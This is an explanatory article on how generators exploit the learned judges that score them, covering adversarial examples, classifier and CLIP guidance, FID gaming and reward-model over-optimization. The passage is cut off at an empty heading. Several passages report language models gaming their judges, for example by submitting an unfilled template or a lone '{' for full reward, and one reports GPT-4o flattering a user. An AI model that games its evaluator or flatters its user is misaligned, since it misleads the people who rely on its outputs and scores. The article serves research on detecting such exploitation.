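# How generators learn to fool the learned judges that guide them

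## What does it mean for a generator to fool its own judge?

A generator is a program that produces things such as images, text or molecules. It can be a neural network or just a search procedure. Many generators rely on a judge, a second model that has learned from data to score what they produce. The judge's score stands in for the target, which is something people care about but can't practically measure thousands of times, such as whether readers would prefer one answer to another or how tightly a molecule binds to a protein.

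Suppose someone asks a phone app for a picture of a goldfinch. The app makes 20 pictures, a classifier (a network that assigns labels to images) gives each one a probability of being a goldfinch, and the app shows the picture with the highest probability. The image model is the generator, the classifier is the judge, and the target is whether the picture really shows a goldfinch. This usually works. But the classifier learned from a finite set of photographs, and it would give 99% to some images that no birdwatcher would accept as a goldfinch. An app that searches hard enough for high scores may end up showing one of those images, even if no part of it intends to fool the classifier.

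Much of the literature calls this reward hacking. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in language model evaluation, also applies the term to programs that game a visible test suite or tamper with the environment that runs it. Exploiting a learned judge is a narrower case, in which the judge's score rises without a matching gain on the target.

### Input gradients and adversarial examples

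To a computer, an image is a list of numbers, one per pixel (or three, for colour). The judge's input gradient is a list of the same length, in which each entry gives the rate at which the score would rise if the corresponding number increased slightly with the others held fixed. Backpropagation, the algorithm used to calculate how to adjust a network's weights during training, can also compute the input gradient. So anyone who has the network can find which small changes to an image raise its score fastest, make them, and repeat.

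An adversarial example is an input with a score that the target does not justify. Such a search can find one by accident, or an attacker can look for one deliberately. The name comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took images that a classifier labelled correctly, picked a wrong label, and searched for the smallest change that would produce it. On every network they studied, they found changes that people could hardly see. AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, labelled a column of altered photographs "ostrich". Random noise does far less damage. On handwritten digits, noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the images hardly readable but still left 51% of them correctly classified, while adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero. A decade of work on attacks and defences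 has followed, and the title of a 2026 paper summarises the current position: *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) explains that such small changes can have a large effect because they add up across many pixels. A very simple judge is enough to show this. Suppose it scores an image of 10,000 pixels, with values between 0 and 1, by multiplying each pixel by a weight and adding up the results. The score is w·x, where w is the list of weights and x the list of pixels, so the input gradient is w. Suppose also that every weight is +1 or −1. Raising each pixel that has a positive weight by 0.01, and lowering each pixel that has a negative weight by the same amount, adds 0.01 to the score per pixel, or 100 in total. Yet each pixel moves by only two or three of the 255 brightness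 steps in an ordinary image file. In general, a change of ε per pixel, signed to match the weights, raises the score by ε·m·n, where n is the number of pixels and m the average size of a weight.

Whether a change of 100 is large depends on how much the score varies between images. If pixels varied independently from image to image with a standard deviation of 0.25, the score would have a standard deviation of 0.25 × √10,000 = 25. The change would therefore raise an average image's score by four standard deviations, to a level that about one unaltered image in 30,000 reaches. Neighbouring pixels in real photographs mostly have similar values, so these figures are only illustrative. Changes of the same size with random signs would typically move the score by about 1, because they would mostly cancel. The matched change has a larger effect on images with more pixels, rising from 0.4 standard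 deviations with 100 pixels to 40 with a million.

Goodfellow and colleagues tried this on a real linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. Shifting each pixel up or down by 0.25 raised the error rate to 99%, though people could still read the images. The paper argues that much the same calculation applies to deep networks, because their designers keep them close to linear to make them easier to train.

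An adversarial example can be made without starting from a real picture. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) searched for images that would get the highest possible confidence from a classifier, whatever they looked like. They got 99.99% confidence for images that people saw as static or abstract patterns. One method followed the input gradient. Another, an evolutionary algorithm, mutated images at random and kept the ones that scored better, so it needed only the classifier's score. Their leading explanation is that a classifier only has to divide the space of all images among its labels. The region it assigns to "starfish" can be far larger than the region occupied by photographs of starfish, and its confidence can be very high deep inside the larger region, where there are no training images. This experiment is closer to what a generator does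 than the ostrich examples are, since a generator also builds its output from scratch.

### Three ways to connect a judge to a generator

A judge can steer the generator while it is still producing an output. That requires a generator that works in steps, and the usual one is a diffusion model. To train a diffusion model, engineers mix random noise into real images, in amounts that range from a trace to nearly everything, and teach a network to predict the noise in each mixture. To make a new image they start from pure noise, let the network estimate the noise, remove a little of it, and repeat until a clean image remains. Lai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Principles of Diffusion Models*, stress that this runs from coarse to fine, with rough structure early and detail late, which leaves room to intervene along the way. Predicting the noise also amounts to estimating the direction in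 which a noisy image would become more probable. (The literature calls that direction the "score", which has nothing to do with a judge's score.)

*Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis* (Dhariwal and Nichol, 2021) popularized classifier guidance. This method adds a second direction at each denoising step, the input gradient of a classifier's log-probability for the label the user wants. A number called the guidance scale sets the strength of that gradient. Engineers normally train the classifier on noisy images because it has to rate half-finished images, which are still noisy.

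Another option is to train the generator's weights on the judge's score. In reinforcement learning, the generator produces outputs, the judge scores them, and the training algorithm makes outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely. The effect lasts after training, and the generator then runs without the judge.

The judge is often a reward model. People compare pairs of outputs for the same prompt and mark the better one, and a network learns to give each output a single numerical score so that the scores predict people's choices. Lambert's online textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the most common kind, the Bradley–Terry model, in which the predicted probability that people prefer output A to output B is 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)), where r_A and r_B are the two scores. If A scores 1 point higher than B, the predicted probability is about 73%, and if it scores 3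 points higher, about 95%. Because the prediction depends only on the difference between scores, adding 10 to every score would change nothing, and a single score has no meaning by itself.

The least invasive option is selection, as in the goldfinch app. In best-of-n sampling, the generator produces n finished outputs and the judge picks the one with the highest score. This needs no gradient and changes no weights.

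All of these methods change the distribution of the generator's outputs, and researchers measure the change with KL divergence. This is the average, over the optimized generator's outputs, of log(p/q), where p is an output's probability under the optimized generator and q is its probability under the original. If nothing has changed, the divergence is 0. If the optimized generator has dropped half of the original's output, by probability, and doubled the probability of the rest, it is log 2, or about 0.69. For best-of-n, the standard formula is log n − (n−1)/n, which gives 1.4 for n = 10, 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10 for n = 60,000. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that this formula is an upper bound. The true divergence is smaller when the generator often repeats the same output.

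KL divergence measures how far a generator has moved, but not in which direction. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, point out that a generator can drift a long way without any change in its scores, while a very small, well-aimed shift can change its behaviour a lot. In their experiments, reinforcement learning produced far more KL divergence than best-of-n did. Two methods can therefore reach the same divergence while putting different amounts of optimization pressure on the judge.

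### A faulty judge and a wrong target

In *Lecture 9* of the textbook's companion course, Lambert calls a reward model's accuracy "a proxy for a proxy" because the model imperfectly reproduces human comparisons, and those comparisons imperfectly reflect what people want. A generator can exploit either gap, and the resulting graphs look much the same.

Lambert gives an example of each. Some language models learned to repeat rare tokens (fragments of words) because a quirk of the reward model's training happened to give them high scores. No rater had preferred such text, and raters would reject it if they saw it, so the high scores are the judge's error and the outputs are adversarial examples in the full sense. Sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, can instead come from the human comparisons themselves, which can put too much weight on supportive and confident answers. A reward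 model that reproduces this bias has learned its data correctly. After an update in April 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4o replied "That's incredibly powerful" to a user who reported feeling like both a god and a prophet. Even a reward model that predicted raters' choices perfectly could reward an answer like that.

Which of the two failures has occurred depends on the target. Flattery may well be the right answer if the target is what people would pick on the spot, but it exploits the judge if the target is what serves them. The remedy also differs, because more comparisons from the same raters should reduce the judge's errors but would only confirm that the raters like flattery. Real cases can be hard to classify. Long, confident answers that score well and help nobody might come from a quirk of the judge or from a real weakness of the raters.

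In both failures, the generator gets better at raising the score, even on new prompts. This differs from ordinary overfitting, where a model memorizes its training examples and does badly on new ones. Lambert uses the term over-optimization for cases where the target first improves with the score and then gets worse.

### Telling improvement from exploitation

The judge's own score can't show whether a generator has improved, because optimization raises that score either way. In *Understanding and Improving Training-free Loss-based Diffusion Guidance*, Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2024) used a standard classifier trained on clean photographs to steer a diffusion model towards the label "indigo bird". The classifier's loss, which is low when it assigns the label a high probability, reached low levels both in a run that worked and in one that failed.

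A rising training curve can be just as misleading. *Debate as Reward* (2026) describes training a language model to propose scientific ideas. The average reward stayed near zero for six epochs (passes through the training data), then rose sharply and was close to the maximum of 1.0 by the eleventh. The model had learned to submit an unfilled template, with text such as "... your detailed explanation here ..." in place of the idea. The judge, also a language model, had the real paper's abstract in its input. It filled in the missing idea from the abstract, compared the result with the same abstract, and awarded full marks. The researchers discovered this by reading high-scoring samples.

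A judge's accuracy on ordinary outputs is weak evidence of how well it will judge the outputs that optimization reaches. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained a small language model on mathematics problems, using other language models to judge whether its answers were correct. On the model's ordinary answers, the six judges measured had a balanced accuracy (the average over right and wrong answers) of 0.93 to 0.99. Yet one of these judges accepted a lone "{" as a correct answer on 63% of problems, and the words "Thought process:" on 61%. In 12 of 21 runs on hard problems, the model learned to exploit a flaw of this sort. The researchers had planted such strings in the model's earlier training data to make this more likely, and they saw no exploitation within 300 training steps in control runs without them. Even so, of two related judges, the more accurate one (0.979)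 was exploited in all three of its hard-problem runs, while the less accurate one (0.933) was exploited in only one.

Even a judge without any such blind spots overstates the gain. Gao and colleagues analyze the case where the judge's score equals true quality plus independent random error. Selecting outputs with high scores then favors those with positive errors as well as those with high quality. If quality and error are both normally distributed with equal variance, an output that scores 2 points above the mean is on average only 1 point above the mean in true quality. True quality still rises with the score in this case, so a gap between the two doesn't by itself prove that the generator has found a blind spot.

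The evidence therefore has to come from something the generator was not optimizing. Human raters are the obvious choice when the target is human preference. In *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance*, Kawar, Ganz and Elad (2022) showed people pairs of images made with the same label and random seed, one guided by an ordinary classifier and the other by the paper's own classifier, and asked which they preferred. But raters are expensive, and detecting small differences requires many of them. They can also share the bias that the judge learned from people like them. Open-ended impressions help with that. Lambert notes that before the GPT-4o update went out, expert testers had said the model "felt off", while no evaluation tracked sycophancy.

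A second judge, trained separately and kept out of the optimization, is a much easier check. Lambert describes a 2022 experiment in which Bai and colleagues split a set of human comparisons in half, trained one reward model on each half, and optimized against only one of them. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains on that model stopped carrying over to the other. Gao and colleagues replaced people altogether with a large "gold" reward model, which supplied all the comparisons for training smaller judges. The gold model therefore defined the target exactly and could score any output with almost no effort.

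A second judge may share the first one's blind spots. Szegedy and colleagues found that many of their adversarial examples also fooled networks trained on entirely separate data. When Nguyen and colleagues tested fooling images on a second network of a different design, trained on the same photographs, roughly one in five got the same label. The share was 64% when the two networks differed only in their random starting weights. The standard automatic measures of image quality have this problem too, since they rely on an image classifier. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, ask whether classifier guidance improves those measures simply because it is adversarial against such classifiers. So if a second judge rejects what the first one rates highly, that is good evidence of exploitation, but agreement between the two is weaker evidence that there was none.

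Some targets allow a direct check. For mathematics problems with known answers, Lyu and colleagues wrote a rule-based program that compared the final answer with the reference, and they hid its verdicts from the model during training. The program agreed with a blind check by hand on 195 of 200 responses. For molecules and proteins, a laboratory can make the candidate and measure how well it binds. This is slow and expensive, so laboratories usually test only a few of the candidates that the judge ranked highest. Measuring binding also doesn't establish that binding was the right target, since a molecule can bind exactly as predicted and still make a poor drug.

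## Does classifier guidance make images that fool the classifier?

Classifier guidance nudges an unfinished image, often hundreds of times, along the gradient that raises a classifier's confidence in the label the user asked for. Someone attacking the classifier would follow the same gradient, but a diffusion model also pulls the image back towards what real images look like at every step. Researchers have disagreed since 2021 about whether that pull is strong enough to keep the images from fooling the classifier. The best evidence suggests that guidance improves images but also fools the classifier to some degree, even when engineers have trained the classifier for guidance.

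### Where the formula comes from

Let x be an image and y a label, say "goldfinch". A diffusion model trained without labels captures how probable images are in general, p(x). The user wants images that are probable given the label, p(x | y). Bayes' rule connects the two:

p(x | y) = p(y | x) · p(x) / p(y)

Here p(y | x) is the probability that image x shows a goldfinch, which is what a classifier estimates. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. The next step is to take the gradient with respect to the pixels, written ∇. The term p(y) then drops out, because it doesn't depend on the image:

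∇log p(x | y) = ∇log p(x) + ∇log p(y | x)

The diffusion model supplies the first term on the right, and the second is the classifier's input gradient. Dieleman's blog post *Guidance* (2022) gives this derivation and later adds the correction that the distributions are those of noisy images at a given step, not finished ones. Guidance therefore normally uses a noise-aware classifier, one trained on noisy images.

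*Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis* turns this into a rule for a single denoising step. Given the current noisy image, the diffusion model predicts a Gaussian (a bell curve in many dimensions) for the slightly cleaner image x_t, with mean μ and covariance Σ, and the sampler draws from it. To respect the label, the sampler should draw from that Gaussian multiplied by p(y | x_t). Doing this exactly is impractical, because it would take the classifier's output for every possible x_t. But if the process has many small steps, Σ is small and x_t lands close to μ. Over such a short distance, a first-order Taylor expansion can replace the classifier's log-probability with a straight line:

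log p(y | x_t) ≈ constant + (x_t − μ)·g

where g is the classifier's gradient at μ. The logarithm of the Gaussian is −½(x_t − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x_t − μ) plus a constant. Adding the straight line and completing the square gives −½(x_t − μ − Σg)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x_t − μ − Σg) plus another constant. This is a Gaussian with the same spread as before and its mean moved from μ to μ + Σg. So all the sampler has to do is shift the mean. With a guidance scale s, the new mean is

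μ + sΣ∇log p(y | x_t)

For a single pixel with a variance of 0.01 and a gradient of 2, the shift is 0.02 at scale 1, or a fifth of a standard deviation. At scale 10 the shift is two standard deviations, which makes the assumption that x_t stays close to μ harder to defend.

At a scale s above 1, the sampler behaves as if the classifier's output were p(y | x)ˢ, because s·log p equals log pˢ. Suppose the classifier gives 90% to one image and 50% to another. At scale 1 the sampler favours the first by a factor of 1.8, and at scale 10 by a factor of 1.8¹⁰, or about 357. Large scales therefore reduce variety and concentrate the generator on the images the classifier scores highest, whether or not they deserve those scores.

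### How researchers score generated images

Most of the evidence on guidance comes from four metrics that all depend on a pretrained image network, usually Inception-v3. This classifier was trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs sorted into 1,000 classes.

The Inception score is high when this network labels each image confidently and the whole set covers many classes. To calculate it, researchers take the KL divergence between each image's label probabilities and the average label probabilities for the set, average this over all images, and raise e to the result. The score is 1 if every image gets the same label probabilities, and 1,000 if the labels are perfectly confident and spread evenly over 1,000 classes. It doesn't measure variety within a class, so a model that had memorized one good photograph per class would score very well.

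Fréchet Inception distance, or FID, compares generated images with real ones. The network turns each image into 2,048 numbers, called features, and FID compares the two sets of features as if both were Gaussian:

FID = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_rΣ_g)^½)

Here μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the features, r stands for real, g stands for generated, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. A lower score is better. With a single feature, the formula reduces to the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. A generator therefore gets a worse score for too little variety as well as for images that look wrong.

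Precision and recall measure those two faults separately. Precision is the share of generated images that fall within the region of feature space that real images occupy. Recall is the share of real images that fall within the region that generated images occupy, so it drops when the generator leaves out some kinds of images.

### Turning up the scale

Dhariwal and Nichol trained a noise-aware classifier on ImageNet and used it to guide two diffusion models that generated 256 × 256 pixel images. The unconditional model had been trained without labels, while the conditional model received the label as an input in addition to the classifier's guidance.

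| Diffusion model | Guidance scale | FID | Inception score | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional | none | 26.2 | 39.7 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Unconditional | 1 | 33.0 | 32.9 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| Unconditional | 10 | 12.0 | 95.4 | 0.76 | 0.44 |
| Conditional | none | 10.9 | 101.0 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| Conditional | 1 | 4.6 | 186.7 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Conditional | 10 | 9.1 | 283.9 | 0.88 | 0.32 |

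Guiding the unconditional model at scale 1 gave a worse FID than no guidance, even though scale 1 should be correct by Bayes' rule. The classifier gave the wanted class a probability of around 50%, but the researchers looked at the images and found that they didn't show that class. At scale 10 the probability rose to nearly 100%, and most images generated for "Pembroke Welsh corgi" now looked like corgis.

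The result at scale 1 is odd. Averaged over ImageNet photographs, the probability of any one class should be about 0.1%, so 50% is far too high for an image that doesn't show the class. In that sense, the weakly guided images had already fooled the classifier. Stronger guidance improved the results, though one might have expected it to make them worse.

Zhao and Schwing (2025), in *Studying Classifier(-Free) Guidance From a Classifier-Centric Perspective*, offer an explanation based on a much simpler case, where the data were single numbers from two narrow clusters around −1 and +1. They kept the diffusion model and the starting noise fixed and swapped the classifier, which largely determined the outcome. With a linear classifier at scale 1, many samples meant for one cluster ended up in the other. Larger scales pushed samples away from the decision boundary, where the classifier is least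 certain. On this account, scale 1 is often too weak to move an image out of the ambiguous region between classes. Zhao and Schwing also found that an unconditional model plus a classifier did not reproduce the behaviour of a model trained with labels, so the formula is only approximate in practice. Weak guidance may not be the only cause, since *Provably Reliable Classifier Guidance via Cross-Entropy Control* (2026) constructs classifiers with very small error that still guide badly.

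For the conditional model, raising the guidance scale from 1 to 10 increased the Inception score from 187 to 284, while recall fell from 0.52 to 0.32 and FID doubled. The images became easier to recognize and less varied. In a finer sweep on smaller images, the same trade-off appeared gradually as the scale increased, and FID was best at an intermediate scale.

Dhariwal and Nichol write that they could raise the scale tenfold "without obtaining adversarial examples". The paper's samples and metrics give this limited support. A viewer can tell when an image isn't a corgi, but not how much of the classifier's confidence comes from the corgi and how much from a faint pattern in the fur. The metrics come from a second classifier trained on the same collection of photographs, and adversarial examples for one such network often fool another.

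### Guidance without a classifier

Ho and Salimans asked whether classifier guidance does well on FID and Inception score only because it amounts to an attack on a classifier. The Inception score is especially vulnerable to such an attack because it is designed to reward confident classification. They also note that classifier guidance resembles GANs (generative adversarial networks), in which a generator learns to get its images past a second network that tries to tell them from real ones. GANs already had a reputation for doing well on these metrics.

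Classifier guidance resembles an adversarial attack closely enough that attackers can use it. In AdvDiff, which *NatADiff* (Collins, French and colleagues, 2025) describes as a form of classifier guidance, the diffusion model is meant to generate one class while a victim classifier's gradient pushes the image towards a different label.

To see whether guidance needs a classifier at all, Ho and Salimans built a version without one. Classifier-free guidance uses a single diffusion model that receives the label during training, except that the training program blanks the label out at random, typically for 10% or 20% of examples. The network thus learns to predict noise both with the label, ε(x, y), and without it, ε(x). During sampling it makes both predictions at every step, and the sampler combines them:

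ε̃ = (1 + w)·ε(x, y) − w·ε(x)

When w is 0, this is the conditional model. A larger w pushes the image past what the model predicts for a goldfinch, and further from what it predicts without the label. For example, if the model predicts 0.30 for some pixel with the label and 0.20 without it, w = 3 gives 4 × 0.30 − 3 × 0.20 = 0.60.

This works like classifier guidance because, by Bayes' rule, the probability of a label given an image is proportional to p(x | y)/p(x). The gradient of its logarithm is therefore the difference between the conditional and unconditional gradients. The diffusion model provides both, so it contains what the paper calls an implicit classifier, even though nobody trained one separately.

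Ho and Salimans give two reasons why their method is not an attack on a classifier. First, the formula contains no classifier gradient. Second, the steps are generally not the gradient of any classifier, including the implicit one. A gradient describes the slopes of a landscape, so the climbs and descents along any path that returns to its start must cancel out. The directions that an unconstrained neural network outputs don't have to meet this condition, and when they don't, there is no landscape of classifier confidence for the sampler to climb.

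The plain reason holds up well, but the subtler one seems weaker because it depends on the network's errors. If the noise predictions were perfect, their difference would be exactly the gradient of the implicit classifier, and the sampler would be following that gradient. Dieleman gives a different reason for expecting this classifier to be hard to fool. An ordinary classifier can ignore most of an image and still get the label right, whereas a model that has to generate the whole image can't. This is an intuition, not an experimental result, and Ho and Salimans caution that classifiers derived from generative models have generally been less accurate than ones trained directly.

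In their experiments on ImageNet at 128 × 128 pixels, raising w from 0 to 0.3 lowered FID from 7.3 to 2.4, better than the 2.97 achieved with classifier guidance. Raising w from 0 to 4 increased the Inception score from 82 to 421 but worsened FID to 21.5. The strongly guided pictures also had saturated colours.

So a sampler can do very well on both metrics without following any classifier's gradient, and good scores alone don't show whether classifier guidance is fooling the classifier. A method might get a high Inception score by drawing clearer goldfinches, or partly through patterns that only classifiers respond to. Telling these apart requires an evaluation that doesn't rely on an ImageNet classifier, and these experiments didn't include one.

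### Metrics that improve while images get worse

The suspicion about the metrics was justified. In *AdvFD*, Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) searched for a single noise pattern that would lower FID when added to a finished generator's images. The pattern was clearly visible, yet it improved FID from 3.31 to 2.56. They also trained a generator directly on a distance like FID. Between training steps 50,000 and 75,000, the distance fell by 29.4% measured with Inception features but rose by 8.5% measured with features from CLIP, a network they did not use in the training.

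Generated images can even get a better (lower) FID than real ones. *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* (Yang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) reports an FID of 1.68 for real ImageNet photographs held out of the reference set, and 0.72 for a generator trained on FID. Many other recent generators also beat the real photographs on this metric, although their images are still easy to tell from real ones. These results show that a better FID can't settle the question, but they don't show that the 2021 scores were inflated, because training on FID is a far more direct way to exploit the metric than classifier guidance.

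A learned judge can also be fooled when guidance doesn't use a classifier's gradient. *Guidance Matters* (2026) measures several automatic scores as the scale of classifier-free guidance increases in Stable Diffusion XL, a text-to-image model. For the prompt "An astronaut riding a horse", the score from HPS v2, a reward model trained on people's preferences between images, rose from 31.5 at scale 5.5 to 32.6 at scale 20, even as the picture began to deteriorate. Most of the other scores also rose over this range, but PickScore (another preference model) and a predictor of aesthetic quality did not.

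The paper's explanation is that people like vivid colours, preference models have learned this, and strong guidance oversaturates images. If so, the raters' taste is partly to blame, along with the judge. Either way, the problem affects research on guidance. When the researchers compared eight newer guidance methods with ordinary classifier-free guidance at an equivalent scale, the win rates of most of them dropped considerably. The researchers had designed one of the eight themselves to raise preference scores in the usual comparison without making better images. Different metrics can also move in opposite directions after the same change. In *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?* (2026), a higher guidance scale in an older version of Stable Diffusion improved the score from ImageReward, another preference model, but made FID worse.

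### Asking people

The most direct test of whether guidance fools its judge came from OpenAI. Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues (2021), in *GLIDE*, built a diffusion model that makes images from captions and compared two ways of guiding it, one of which used CLIP as the judge. CLIP consists of an image network f and a caption network g, each of which outputs a list of numbers. Its training on captioned pictures makes the dot product f(x)·g(c) large when caption c belongs to image x and small when it doesn't. CLIP guidance puts this product where the classifier's log-probability used to be, so the mean of each denoising step becomes

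μ + sΣ∇(f(x_t)·g(c))

The researchers had trained the guiding CLIP model on noisy images with the same noise schedule as the diffusion model, so unfamiliarity with noise can't explain what followed.

They varied the strength of CLIP guidance and classifier-free guidance and plotted the metrics against each other. Classifier-free guidance gave the better, or nearly the better, trade-off between FID and Inception score and between precision and recall. But CLIP guidance could raise the CLIP score, which measures how well images match their captions, much further than classifier-free guidance could.

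Nichol and colleagues suspected that CLIP guidance was finding adversarial examples for the CLIP model that calculated the score, rather than following captions more closely as the result seemed to show. The scoring model was the public version of CLIP, which was smaller than the guiding model and trained on clean images. But half of the guiding model's training mixture was the dataset used to train public CLIP. If the suspicion was right, the images exploited weaknesses that both models shared.

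To find out, the researchers showed people pairs of images and asked which one matched the caption better or looked more photorealistic. They first used such comparisons to find the best scale for each method, which was 2.0 for CLIP guidance and 3.0 for classifier-free guidance. They then compared the methods at those scales, collecting 1,000 judgments for each question and counting a tie as half a win for each side. The results are Elo ratings, the system that chess players use:

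| Question put to the raters | Classifier-free guidance | CLIP guidance | No guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which image matches the caption better? | 110.9 | 29.3 | −106.2 |
| Which image looks more photorealistic? | 82.7 | −73.2 | −88.6 |

A lead of d points corresponds to a win rate of 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)), so classifier-free guidance would beat CLIP guidance about 62% of the time on caption match and 71% on photorealism. The raters' preferences thus contradicted the CLIP score on caption match, which the score is supposed to measure.

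The ratings imply that CLIP guidance would still beat no guidance 69% of the time on caption match, but only 52% on photorealism. Its images did follow the captions better, but by less than the CLIP score suggested. This is partial exploitation, in which the target improves but the judge's score improves more than it should.

The cause of the inflated score is less certain than the inflation itself. The raters' verdict fits the adversarial explanation well, but the study didn't isolate the features that raised the score. In addition, the CLIP scores came from 64 × 64 pixel images, while the raters saw versions that a second diffusion model had enlarged to 256 × 256 pixels.

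### Asking other classifiers

Dinh, Liu and Xu (2023), in *Rethinking Conditional Diffusion Sampling with Progressive Guidance*, looked for the same problem in ordinary classifier guidance, again with a noise-aware judge. They show images that the classifier confidently assigns to the wanted class even though the features look wrong to a person. In one image meant to show a leopard, the animal had no proper face.

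Their explanation is that a classifier's probabilities add up to 1, so raising the probability of "leopard" lowers those of "tiger" and "panther". This also suppresses the features that all big cats share, such as the general shape of the face. The features that remain are those that best separate leopards from everything else, and they may be little more than a pattern of noise that the classifier happens to associate with the word.

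The proposed remedy, progressive guidance, lets related classes contribute to the gradient while the image is still mostly noise. In the leopard example, the starting weights were 0.0022 for leopard, 0.0016 for tiger and 0.0014 for panther, with the rest spread over the other classes. Leopard's weight rose to 0.36 halfway through and 0.99 by the end. Early images had clear tiger features, and the final one was a convincing leopard.

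Dinh and colleagues tested the finished images on several classifiers that had not been used for guidance, assuming that an image that fools one network is unlikely to fool several. They adjusted the guidance scales so that ordinary classifier guidance and progressive guidance had almost the same FID. On average, the outside classifiers recognized the intended class in 79.7% of images from ordinary guidance and 85.0% from progressive guidance. In a separate comparison, classifier-free guidance reached 87.1% at a somewhat better FID, but it needed 487 GPU-hours to make 50,000 images, while the classifier-guided methods in that comparison needed 341.

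The difference of about five points suggests that some classifier-guided images scored higher with the classifier that guided them than they should have. The remaining 20% shouldn't be counted as adversarial examples, because classifiers of these types also mislabel roughly a fifth or more of real ImageNet photographs. The test could also miss images that exploit a weakness shared by all the networks.

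Guidance can also produce bad images without fooling the classifier. Dinh and colleagues describe another failure, which their method doesn't fix, where the diffusion model's own direction outweighs the classifier's. The resulting image doesn't show the wanted class, and the guiding classifier correctly gives that class a low probability.

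## Why can an accurate classifier give misleading gradients?

Training adjusts a classifier's outputs, but guidance uses the gradients of those outputs, which measure how they change as the pixels change. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, is the average of −log p over the training images, where p is the probability the classifier gives to the correct label. If a classifier gives "goldfinch" a probability of 90% on a photograph of a goldfinch, the loss for that photograph is 0.105, regardless of how a small change to the pixels would affect the probability.

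Training constrains the slopes indirectly. If the classifier must give 90% to one photograph and 2% to a similar one, its output must drop somewhere along the line between them. But this fixes only the average slope along that line, and a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels can change in about 150,000 independent directions. A guided sampler also passes through images unlike any in the training set. Even a noise-aware classifier may not have been trained on anything like a strongly guided image.

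### A small ripple with a steep slope

Suppose an "image" is a single number x and there are only two labels. The classifier calculates a logit, L, and turns it into a probability, 1/(1 + e^−L). Let the true logit be 2x, and suppose the classifier has instead learned

2x + 0.01·sin(10,000x)

A sine stays between −1 and 1, so the logit is off by at most 0.01 and the probability by at most 0.0025. The predicted label can change only where the true probability is within about a quarter of a percentage point of 50%, so hardly any test set would reveal the difference.

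The ripple 0.01·sin(10,000x) has slope 100·cos(10,000x), which ranges from −100 to 100. The true slope is 2, so the classifier's slope ranges from −98 to 102 and has the wrong sign at about 49% of points. In general, a ripple a·sin(kx) changes the output by at most a but changes the slope by up to a·k, so however small a is, a large enough k makes the slope useless.

Guidance follows the slope of log p, which is the logit's slope times 1 − p. Where p is 50%, the correct slope is 1, but the error can reach 50.

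With one pixel, this ripple can send a sampler the wrong way, but it can't produce an adversarial example, because it adds at most 0.01 at any x. Ripples from many pixels can add up to produce one. Suppose each of 10,000 pixels contributes a ripple with the same k and a height of only 0.001. On an ordinary image the ripples are at unrelated points in their cycles and mostly cancel, leaving a total of about 0.07. A search with small enough steps can bring every ripple to its peak, for a total of 10, without changing any pixel by more than about 0.0003. That would raise a probability of 50% to 99.995%. The ripples would hardly affect a method that only compared the scores of ordinary images.

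Nobody expects a trained network to contain a neat sine wave. The example only shows that a low loss doesn't rule out terrible slopes.

### Changing the gradient without changing the loss

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, prove that some gradients can be anything at all without any effect on loss or accuracy. A classifier with many labels calculates a logit f_i for each label i and converts the logits to probabilities with the softmax function:

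p_i = e^(f_i) / Σ_j e^(f_j)

Adding the same function g(x) to every logit multiplies the numerator and every term of the denominator by e^(g(x)), which cancels. The probabilities stay the same on every image, and so do the loss and the accuracy. But the gradient of each logit changes by ∇g, and g can be any differentiable function. If g(x) is 1,000 times v·x, where v is a picture of a teapot, the teapot will dominate the gradient of every logit.

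*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) shows the effect in VGG19, a standard image classifier, using heatmaps meant to locate a soccer ball in a photograph. After the network was altered, heatmaps based on the logits highlighted the upper left corner instead, while those based on the softmax outputs didn't change.

This proof doesn't apply to the gradient used in classifier guidance, though Kawar and colleagues cite it as a reason to distrust guidance. Guidance uses the gradient of log p_i, not of f_i. Srinivas and Fleuret point out that if adding g leaves p_i the same everywhere, it also leaves the gradient of log p_i the same. A result in their appendix does apply to guidance. They add a ripple ε·sin(mx) to the loss itself, which changes the loss by at most ε and its slope by up to m·ε per pixel. So the gradient used in guidance can be badly wrong even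 when the loss barely changes, though the loss can't stay exactly the same on every possible image.

Their experiments show that a trained network's accuracy is only loosely related to how useful its gradients are. They trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, both in the usual way and with each of three extra terms in the loss. One term penalized large logit gradients. Another, score matching, pushed these gradients towards the direction in which an image becomes more probable, and "anti-score-matching" did the reverse. The researchers then started from random inputs, followed each network's logit gradient towards a chosen class, and used a separately trained classifier to label the results.

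| Training | Accuracy on photographs | Generated images recognized as the chosen class |
|---|---|---|
| Usual | 78.0% | 59.5% |
| Gradient penalty | 76.6% | 80.1% |
| Anti-score-matching | 74.9% | 16.4% |
| Score matching | 72.2% | 72.8% |

The anti-score-matched network was more accurate than the score-matched one, but its gradients were far worse for making images. The images in this test were generated by following the gradients of the logits, without a diffusion model, and none looked realistic, so the percentages don't carry over to guidance.

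### When a low loss does guarantee good guidance

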